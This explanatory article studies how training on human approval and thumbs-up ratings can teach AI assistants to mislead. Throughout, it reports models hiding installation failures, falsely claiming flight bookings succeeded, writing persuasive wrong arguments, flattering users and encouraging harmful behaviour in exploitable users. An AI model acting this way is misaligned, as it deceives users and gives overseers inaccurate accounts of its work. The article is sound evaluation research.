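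Lang and colleagues find a similar threshold in a more detailed example, where an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. A visible CUDA failure lowers the user's reward by 5, and a hidden one lowers it by 5 + r. When CUDA is worth attempting, training favors hiding failures if an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). If a hidden failure is twice as bad as a visible one, the evaluator has to be more than 50% sure that a failure is being hidden for training to discourage hiding. Lang and colleagues also trained agents in a simulation with a simulated evaluator, and the agents switched behaviour where the formula predicted. This is a good check on the algebra, but it isn't evidence of how suspicious real people are.

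### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a trained policy with the policy that is truly best for the user. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the best policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value than the best policy.

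In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, explained both to Filan with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is sweeping the dirt under the couch. Overjustification is taking a detour through the living room with the broom so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see him working.

In the invented example, hiding errors is deceptive inflation because, compared with honest reporting, it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 0.48 and the apparent value from 0.38 to 0.76. It isn't overjustification, because the underestimation error stays at 0.12. Like the flattering chat models in the first section, the assistant can do this without intending to.

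Comparing an assistant with the best policy avoids calling it deceptive merely because some other assistant would have taught the user more. Emmons described an assistant that does nothing, and so leaves its user knowing less about the phone book than one that reads it aloud. Few people would call doing nothing deceptive. But the comparison has an odd consequence, which Filan pointed out. If the best possible assistant would happen to teach the user a great deal, a more ordinary one that teaches less might count as deceptive.

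In the paper's example of overjustification, an assistant installs the programming language Python and then decides whether to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log. The assistant can choose verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the user would rather not see.

In the paper's example, the result is worth 6 if both packages install quietly, 1 if the assistant stops after Python, and 0 if it tries NumPy and fails. Suppose NumPy installs half the time and a long log lowers the value of a success by 1. Two users see a log that mentions only Python. The suspicious user thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed too, and the trusting user puts the chance at 90%.

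| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value, suspicious user | Apparent value, trusting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries NumPy with the default log | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Tries NumPy with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The default log is best for both users, but neither rates it highest. The suspicious user prefers the verbose log. This is overjustification, because the user no longer underrates successful installations but loses 0.5 in true value. The trusting user gives the highest rating when the assistant stops after installing Python, which is deceptive inflation, because the assistant gets most of the credit for installing NumPy without risking a visible failure.

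Taken literally, the definitions also count stopping after Python as overjustification for the trusting user. The underestimation error falls to 0 only because there are no successful NumPy installations left to underestimate. A tester who finds overjustification should therefore check what the system did before concluding that it was showing off its work.

Emmons regards overjustification less as a new danger than as a burden that caution places on the user. Filan is inclined to welcome a system that works hard to keep people informed. Either can be right, depending on how useful the information is. If a long log will help someone find faults next month, the developer should include that benefit in the true value. Verbose logging may then be the best policy, in which case it isn't overjustification.

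### Why one of the two must appear

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues applies to a policy that maximizes apparent value but not true value. Such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that maximizes true value but not apparent value.

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best policy's. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation. It can grow only if overestimation rises, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation falls, which is overjustification. In the invented example, the gap grows from −0.12 to 0.36, entirely because overestimation rises.

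*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favor by at least as much as the true value falls. In the example, the error shifts by 0.48 and the true value falls by 0.10.

A tester can also aim to show that the evaluator's average error never differs by more than 0.05 between any two policies the system could learn. If so, the policy with the highest apparent value is at most 0.05 worse for the user than the best available one. A constant error is harmless because an evaluator who overrates every assistant by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

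Evidence that users overrate an assistant doesn't prove that their feedback is training it badly. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the evaluator overrates an action that is the best available, and another in which training selects a poor action that the evaluator underrates. To find out whether the feedback is training the assistant badly, a tester has to compare the assistant's behaviour with the alternatives.

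The last part of the proof applies to any two policies where one looks better and the other is better, with or without RLHF. For example, it applies when a manager picks the most impressive of several assistants. Lang and colleagues also extend their argument to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Testing the assumptions

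The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that feedback is unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value. It also assumes that the evaluator weighs probabilities correctly, makes random mistakes in a known pattern, and always draws the same conclusion from the same observation. No real training process meets all of these conditions.

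Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected values like this, but they consider the assumption generous, because the problems appear even with an evaluator this capable. Lang and Forré replace the least realistic part of the assumption, that the evaluator assigns probabilities to every sequence of events on a computer. In their model, the evaluator judges a limited set of features, such as whether the software was installed and whether anything else broke.

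Their model also covers evaluators who can see everything and still misjudge it. Someone can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. In a 2017 experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes rewarded it for being in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. When testers list what an evaluator can't see, they should include whatever the evaluator lacks the time or skill to check.

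Human error can also make it reasonable to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant with exactly the same goals as the user. If the user makes more mistakes when given complete information, even this assistant may do better by leaving something out, so a short log isn't necessarily a sign of a bad training signal.

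In practice, the most important assumption is that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed, because people do learn what to expect from an assistant. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, apparent value equals true value on average. In the invented example, a user who knows that the assistant hides every error thinks a clean log is as likely as not to hide one, and values it at 0.40. If the user knows that the assistant reports every error, they value a clean log at 1, and honest reporting looks worth 0.50 on average, so it correctly scores higher than hiding errors.

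Emmons and colleagues show that something similar is possible while the assistant is still changing. A user who knows how the assistant started out, how it is updated and how its environment works can keep their beliefs *calibrated*, meaning that things they consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Hidden information still leaves them less certain than they could have been.

But this solution requires the same clean log to get a different score depending on which policy produced it. A reward model that sees only the log has to give it a single score, which causes problems even if the user is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the assistant hides a quarter of its failures while the developer is collecting feedback. Out of eight installations, four succeed and the assistant hides one of the four failures, so five logs are clean. Four of those five are successes, so the user's belief of 0.8 is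 exactly right. Apparent and true value are both 0.475.

The reward model nevertheless learns that a clean log is worth 0.76 and a reported failure 0, so training pushes the assistant to hide every failure. Once it does, only half of clean logs come from successful installations. If the developer then collects new feedback, an accurate user will lower the value of a clean log to 0.40, still above 0. Because half of all installations succeed, the chance that a clean log reflects a success never falls below 50%, so an accurate belief stays well above the one-in-six threshold below which reporting failures would score higher. A tester could survey these users, find that their beliefs were correct on average, and still have a signal that rewards hiding failures.

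If evaluators tried to compensate by marking down every clean log, it would backfire in this example. Clean logs would score lower than reported failures, so the assistant would do best by failing on purpose and reporting it. Emmons told Filan that choosing strategically how to interpret observations can lead to better behaviour, but Lang and colleagues construct another case in which no pattern of answers from the evaluator would lead ordinary RLHF to the best policy. A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes, but not always, infer the true values from the feedback.

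The more direct solution is to make hidden failures look different from successes, such as by running the software after installation and showing the user whether it works. Occasional spot checks may not be enough. If the user still valued unchecked clean logs at 0.76 and rated an exposed failure at −0.2, the checks would have to expose about 79% of hidden failures before honesty scored higher than hiding them. If the user rated each exposed failure at −3 instead, exposing just over 20% would be enough.

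## Testing chat models trained on human approval

A training signal that could reward false beliefs may not do so in practice. To find out, a tester measures how often evaluators approve of the system's answers and how often those answers are correct, both before and after training. If both rates rise, the system has probably improved. If only approval rises, training has changed the evaluators' assessment without making the answers more accurate. Correctness can also rise without approval when the system improves in ways people can't see.

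### A before-and-after test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran a widely cited test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Their models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the numerical results are mostly of historical interest, but the design is still worth copying.

The study used two tasks with checkable answers. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had about 34 tests on average.

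Wen and colleagues then trained the models on approval. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a third, so they watched how their evaluators checked code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

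Thirty-five people hired online judged answers to 250 reading questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged programs for 250 coding questions. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

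| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses these results, reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the reading model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences.

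The last column is the most useful one for a tester, because overall approval can hide a large change. In the second row, approval rose by only 6 points while the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24. (That column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures compare like with like.)

The evaluators put similar effort into checking both versions. They used the full three minutes on reading answers from each, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540. But the trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch. On the reading task, the earlier model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued consistently for a single choice and made up more convincing evidence. In one programming example, the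 trained model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's code passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read and its mistake was easy to find.

### Training on correct answers instead

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training the models again, this time rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. They had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Anyone repeating the test should include this comparison.

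Training rewarded only the reading model's choice, not the quality of its explanations. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence rose and became more accurate.

Without this comparison, a sceptic could say that the training code was broken or that the models were too weak to improve. The comparison also shows that a company choosing between the two trained models by approval would pick the one trained on approval and discard the one that was right more often.

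A model that is right but unconvincing isn't ideal either, because people may ignore its advice. A developer could reward correctness and clear explanations separately, but would then need to check that the explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### Could the model have been right?

Researchers trying to build on the reading result found a serious problem with it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training setup may explain a significant part of the findings.

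The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two choices and the argument itself, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

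They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Training on the general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at around 50%, the level of guessing.

The fixes changed several things at once. When Chandna and colleagues put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text prevented learning. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

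According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human evaluators often can't check everything. That is true of many evaluators, but a developer training a model to answer questions about a text would normally at least show the model the text.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size, but not the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers. The reading experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that if a model can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect one, training will improve the model's argument instead. Before blaming the evaluators, a tester should therefore check that the system had enough information to do the task and that the reward depended on whether the system did the task.

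A model can also use more misleading language without giving any false answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of replies with a perfect rating of 5 rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering (using true statements to mislead) by 4.1%. All four also rose in a marketplace test. These figures measure the wording of the replies, which suggests that people may form false beliefs. A tester would have to look at what people went on to buy or decide to learn whether anyone was worse off.

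### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Unlike users, the evaluators in Wen's experiment judged answers to other people's questions. Users' messages also give the model information about them. Williams and colleagues, whose model learned to lie about failed flight bookings, studied what happens when training can exploit this information.

The researchers used a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up data because users rarely see two answers to the same request. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated the replies as those users would, and training made highly rated replies more likely. In each of four settings, the researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

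| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Encourage them |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool returns an error they can't see | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
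| A user's question about politics reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour also increased in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, because many people would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the users reward good advice. The rest were exploitable, and their background details suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else properly. It could also learn this from other cues, so the result didn't depend on labelling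 people as gullible.

A model can earn more approval by treating users differently. Suppose 98 out of 100 users reward good advice and 2 reward encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets 100. The gain is small, but the feedback doesn't penalize treating the groups differently.

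### Why ordinary tests missed it

A problem that affects only the exploitable 2% of users hardly changes the average score. If the replies to those users deserve 1 out of 5 and all the others deserve 5, the average is still 4.92. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from the exploitable group.

Standard tests can also miss the behaviour because their fixed prompts may not contain the cues that trigger it, and a larger sample wouldn't solve this. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through published tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model.

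Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the tests even less informative. Test scores improved, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats remained, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. A developer relying on the scores would have concluded that the model had become safer.

Another fix used a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather. That reply contains no false statement for a judge to catch, but a tester would notice the problem by checking whether users who asked for a flight ended up with one, or at least knew to look elsewhere.

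The models' written reasoning wasn't reliable either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

An AI judge did catch blatant cases when it read replies to the same kinds of users as those in the model's training. It identified harm in the therapy-style and political conversations but could miss the subtler steering in the other two settings. Testers should therefore draw their test conversations from the people whose feedback trained the system, and report results separately for different kinds of users. Outside auditors usually can't do this because they don't have the training conversations.

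### How much simulated users can prove

The obvious objection is that no real person gave this feedback. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and in the therapy-style chats they decided which users would reward encouragement and what clues would identify them. Williams and colleagues accept that the feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. They reply that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, and that training real models on vulnerable people would be costly and possibly unethical.

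The objection is more damaging in some settings than in others. The booking result assumes only that users can't see the tool's error and that they prefer hearing that they have a ticket, both of which are true of almost everyone. The targeting result requires more, because some real users must reward harmful encouragement, be identifiable from what they write, and be common enough in the data for training to pick up the pattern. The simulation shows what training does with such feedback, but not how much of it a company actually receives.

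Williams and colleagues also cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people are vulnerable to something similar. Critics including Carroll, who co-led the research on simulated users, have since weakened that support. They still think that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider the experimental evidence poor for paid annotators, but say that feedback from users has already caused the problem in real products.

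Both experiments and the partial rerun by Chandna and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. A more capable model might solve the task more often, leaving fewer failures to conceal, or it might be better at inferring what each user wants to hear. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a real product is the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, for which OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's account is useful to testers mainly because it describes how the update passed the company's checks.

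OpenAI ran automated tests of the new version's skills, such as maths, coding and conversation, as well as safety tests, and had its own experts try it. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one. The company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B results.

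Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their concern, so it had to weigh a vague impression against good quantitative results. It released the model because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing that the update had been trained to increase. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people should do well when compared on thumbs-ups. The test gave OpenAI approval figures for both versions but didn't measure whether the advice was sound. Wen's design would have required that measurement.

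The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes make a bad update easier to catch, but they don't remove users' ratings from training.

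The case can't show how much of the flattery came from those ratings, because OpenAI published no figures and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Meta's problems with predicted thumbs-ups

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives a more specific explanation of what goes wrong. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. The team also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

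In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations agreed well with the annotators' preferences and generally rose from version 7 to version 12. But the team found four reasons not to use such predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

People often don't react to a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predictor scores a long answer higher than a question. A travel assistant trained this way might guess which New York airport the user wants instead of asking.

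As with hearts, users tend to react at the end of a conversation, when the model thanks them or wishes them good night, so the predictor learns to reward pleasantries and flattery.

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognizing the activity without assessing the reply. Finally, the predictor can rely too heavily on the mood of earlier messages. If a user is already delighted, it gives the next reply a high score regardless of its quality.

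These faults arise because a thumbs-up depends on the reply and also on when people click, what they are doing and how the conversation has gone. They can occur even when users are neither gullible nor mistaken.

Nie and colleagues also had a failed release, version 12. Their reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, the highest win rate of any release, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When Meta tested version 12 on the public, use among people who chatted with the characters fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited mistakes in the reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the user and tester win rates, as a warning.

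After this, Meta chose not to use predicted user reactions as direct rewards. It still uses predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations to help choose which of several candidate replies to include in the training data. This limits how much the model can exploit the predictor's mistakes, but the predictor's biases can still affect which examples the model learns from.

Meta wanted to improve engagement, which it measured by how often and how much people used the characters. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less. If flattery had kept them chatting for longer, it would have counted as a success by the same measure. Meta's findings are good evidence that thumbs-ups are a faulty target, even for a company that wants engagement, but we can't tell from them whether the successful versions left users better off.

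### Ratings of conversations that distort beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly for harm to users in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call these three kinds of *distortion potential*. A reply could distort a user's beliefs by confirming their theory about a government plot, their value judgments by declaring a partner "toxic", or their actions by providing a complete script for a break-up message.

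The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. Among the severe ratings, potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The classifier's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time, so they can show broad patterns, but the exact rates are uncertain.

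Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

A potentially harmful response may do no harm, since a user might read a confident judgment of their partner and ignore it. The researchers therefore also looked for signs in the conversation that distortion had actually happened.

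| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-ups compared with average |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher for all three |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own | Much lower |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

One explanation is that people can't mark a reply down for a mistake they haven't noticed. Someone who now believes in the plot may thank the chatbot for revealing it, whereas someone who sent a message the chatbot wrote and then watched the relationship break down knows that something went wrong. This explanation fits the flight example and is the main argument for collecting feedback after people have seen the results.

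But the method partly produces this contrast, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted actions and value judgments. People who had just written that they regretted following the chatbot's advice would be unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Users who acted on bad advice and never realized it, or never came back to say so, wouldn't appear in that group. The low ratings therefore apply to distortion that users noticed, and don't show that people usually notice it.

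The higher ratings for distortion potential don't prove that distortion causes approval. Suppose people who come for reassurance give a thumbs-up 90% of the time whatever the reply, and everyone else does so 80% of the time. If most of the distorting replies go to the first group, those replies will get higher ratings even though distortion has no effect. The researchers found the same pattern across topics, so subject matter can't be the whole explanation, but people discussing the same topic can still want different things. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Finding out requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to flattering or candid replies.

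Sharma and colleagues did run one test in which the request stayed the same and only the reply varied, although it used a preference model (another name for a reward model) instead of people. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. The share of distorting replies among those picked stayed about the same as the groups grew, whereas it should have risen if the preference model favoured such replies.

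So the preference model was less of a problem than users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest, at least on these deliberately difficult prompts. But it did nothing to discourage such replies, so a developer who wants fewer of them would have to add something else to the reward.

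## Comparing satisfaction ratings with verified results

A company that already collects satisfaction ratings can find out what they measure without training a model. It can take a sample of conversations, check its own records to see whether the assistant did what each customer needed, and compare the success rates of well-rated and poorly rated conversations.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes an audit of this kind by researchers at Amazon. The researchers examined a common way of choosing between versions of a customer-service agent. One language model plays the customer and chats with each version, another grades the transcripts, and the company releases the version with the better grades. Developers often validate the grader by checking that it agrees with people's satisfaction ratings, which helps only if the satisfying conversations are the ones in which the agent did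 its job.

### How the audit worked

The main tasks came from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles requests to a simulated shop or airline. In a typical shop task, the agent has to identify the customer, find the order, make the right change and confirm it. A program then checks whether the shop's database contains the correct changes.

Three people read 150 of the transcripts and rated how satisfying each was, from 1 to 7. They didn't know which version of the agent they were reading, what grades the AI judges had given or whether the task had succeeded. Bodhwani and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as satisfied.

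| Panel's rating | Conversations | Failed tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 110 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All | 150 | 86 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction ratings did not predict whether the agent had done the task. Its ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back did not predict success either. The agent had failed the task in 63.3% of the conversations that the panel rated highly for helpfulness.

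With only 40 satisfied conversations, the true failure rate for such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 73%. But across all 150 conversations, higher ratings went with slightly less success (a correlation of −0.15), so a strong positive link between ratings and success is unlikely.

### Why the base rate matters

A failure rate of 57.5% among satisfied customers means little without the *base rate*, the failure rate of all the conversations in the sample. If 90% of them had failed, a satisfied rating would have been quite good evidence of success. When a company's agent usually works, it is easier to overestimate how much the ratings show. Suppose 5% of all conversations fail, and so do 5% of the satisfied ones. The company could truthfully announce that 95% of its satisfied customers got what they needed, even though the ratings carried no information about success.

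A simple way to make the comparison is to divide one rate by the other:

relative risk = failure rate among satisfied conversations ÷ failure rate among all conversations

A result of 1 means that the rating is uninformative, and a result near 0 means that satisfied conversations almost never fail.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had AI judges grade about 3,700 conversations by 25 agents. They gave one judge only the conversation and had it rate how the conversation felt to the customer. They gave another the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent sent to the database.

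| Who gave the rating | Failure rate, satisfied | Failure rate, all | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% | 1.00 |
| AI judge that saw only the conversation | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| AI judge that also saw the goal and tool calls | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.50 |

Relying only on conversations that the better-informed judge accepted halved the risk of failure. About 54% of the conversations it did not accept had failed. The conversation-only judge did slightly better than the base rate at this cut-off, but across its whole scale it was no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

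Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its ability. That is plausible, but the two judges also had different instructions. The judge with more evidence had to prioritize following company policy and completing the task, while the other had to imagine being the shopper. Part of the improvement may have come from better instructions.

The paper tests several results against a fixed ceiling of 20% instead of the base rate, and any rating will exceed that ceiling if enough of the tasks are hard. For example, people rated 31 conversations with AI maths tutors at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those (38.7%) contained wrong answers. Those ratings could still be informative if the lower-rated conversations were wrong far more often.

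When the researchers used a different model to play the customers in one set of shop tasks, the failure rate among conversations accepted by the better-informed judge rose from 43.6% to 66.7%. The base rate helps to explain this rise too, because the new customers were harder to serve and the overall failure rate rose from about 68% to 79%. The relative risk rose from 0.64 to 0.84, so the judge did become less informative, but by less than the rise among accepted conversations suggests.

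For a live product, the base rate should come only from conversations that customers rated. Customers who leave ratings may have had easier or harder problems than those who don't, and mixing the two groups would distort the comparison.

### Breaking an agent on purpose

Another way to test a satisfaction metric is to impair the system deliberately and see whether the metric falls. Bodhwani and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations with the same instructions and tools. Eight let the model work more or less normally. The other four severely impaired it, for instance by cutting off replies after a few dozen words or ending the conversation after six steps.

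The working versions completed about 65% of their tasks and the crippled ones about 5%. The panel's average rating fell only from about 4.2 to 3.3 out of 7.

The averages hide an important difference between the crippled versions. Three of them received the three lowest ratings of the 12. The version that stopped after six steps completed no tasks at all, yet its average of 4.6 was the second highest. Replies that break off mid-sentence look wrong to any reader, whereas a polite conversation that ends just before the agent changes the order can look perfectly good. (The panel read at most about a dozen conversations per version on average, so small differences between versions mean little.)

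A company could run the same test by disconnecting its assistant's booking tool in a simulation. If satisfaction ratings stay high, they reflect how the conversation went rather than whether the assistant made the booking.

Checking whether each conversation had finished was another easy way to catch the crippled versions. This free check separated them from working versions about as well as a paid AI judge did. But it is useful only for that kind of fault. Among 1,485 failures by the 25 ordinary agents, 96.5% of the conversations had ended normally.

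### Ranking agents and measuring success

A metric can rank agents correctly without showing how often each one succeeds. Suppose three agents complete 40%, 60% and 80% of their tasks and satisfy 80%, 90% and 95% of their customers. Satisfaction ranks them in the right order, but a rule that releases any agent with at least 80% satisfaction would approve the first agent, which fails 60% of its tasks.

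The better-informed judge was very good at ranking. Its order for the 25 agents had a correlation of 0.94 with the order by tasks completed. It made many mistakes about individual conversations, but a lot of those cancelled out when the researchers averaged over all of an agent's conversations. Four of the agents show how the two kinds of judge differed:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Conversation-only rating (1–7) | Better-informed rating (1–7) |
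|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37% | 5.60 | 2.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5.56 | 5.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 5.97 | 5.00 |

A judge that saw only the conversations found Qwen3 32B as satisfying as GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 completed twice as many tasks. A judge with more information preferred GPT-5.4 to Qwen3 32B, but it also preferred GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which completed more tasks.

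The main judge ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, compared with under 1% of pairs with a larger difference. Some of these apparent errors may be due to chance in the success rates, most of which are uncertain by 3 or 4 points. Still, a company usually compares a new version with a slightly older one, so it most needs the judge to be right about close pairs.

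Averaging four AI judges' scores didn't help, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to choose between two agents when their scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs. The company then has to check actual results for the pairs that were too close.

### How far the panel stands in for customers

The panel members read about other people's orders and had no refunds of their own at stake. Real customers know what they asked for and have a reason to check that they got it, so their ratings might match actual success more closely, especially after a few days. Immediately after the chat, though, most customers can't see the company's database any better than the panel could.

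The database check is also an imperfect measure of the customer's situation, because it compares the final records with what they should be under the company's rules. An agent that grants a forbidden refund fails the check, although the customer is better off and probably satisfied. Such failures would weaken the link between satisfaction and success without anyone holding a false belief. A company auditing its own ratings should count them separately from cases where the customer wrongly thinks the agent has solved the problem.

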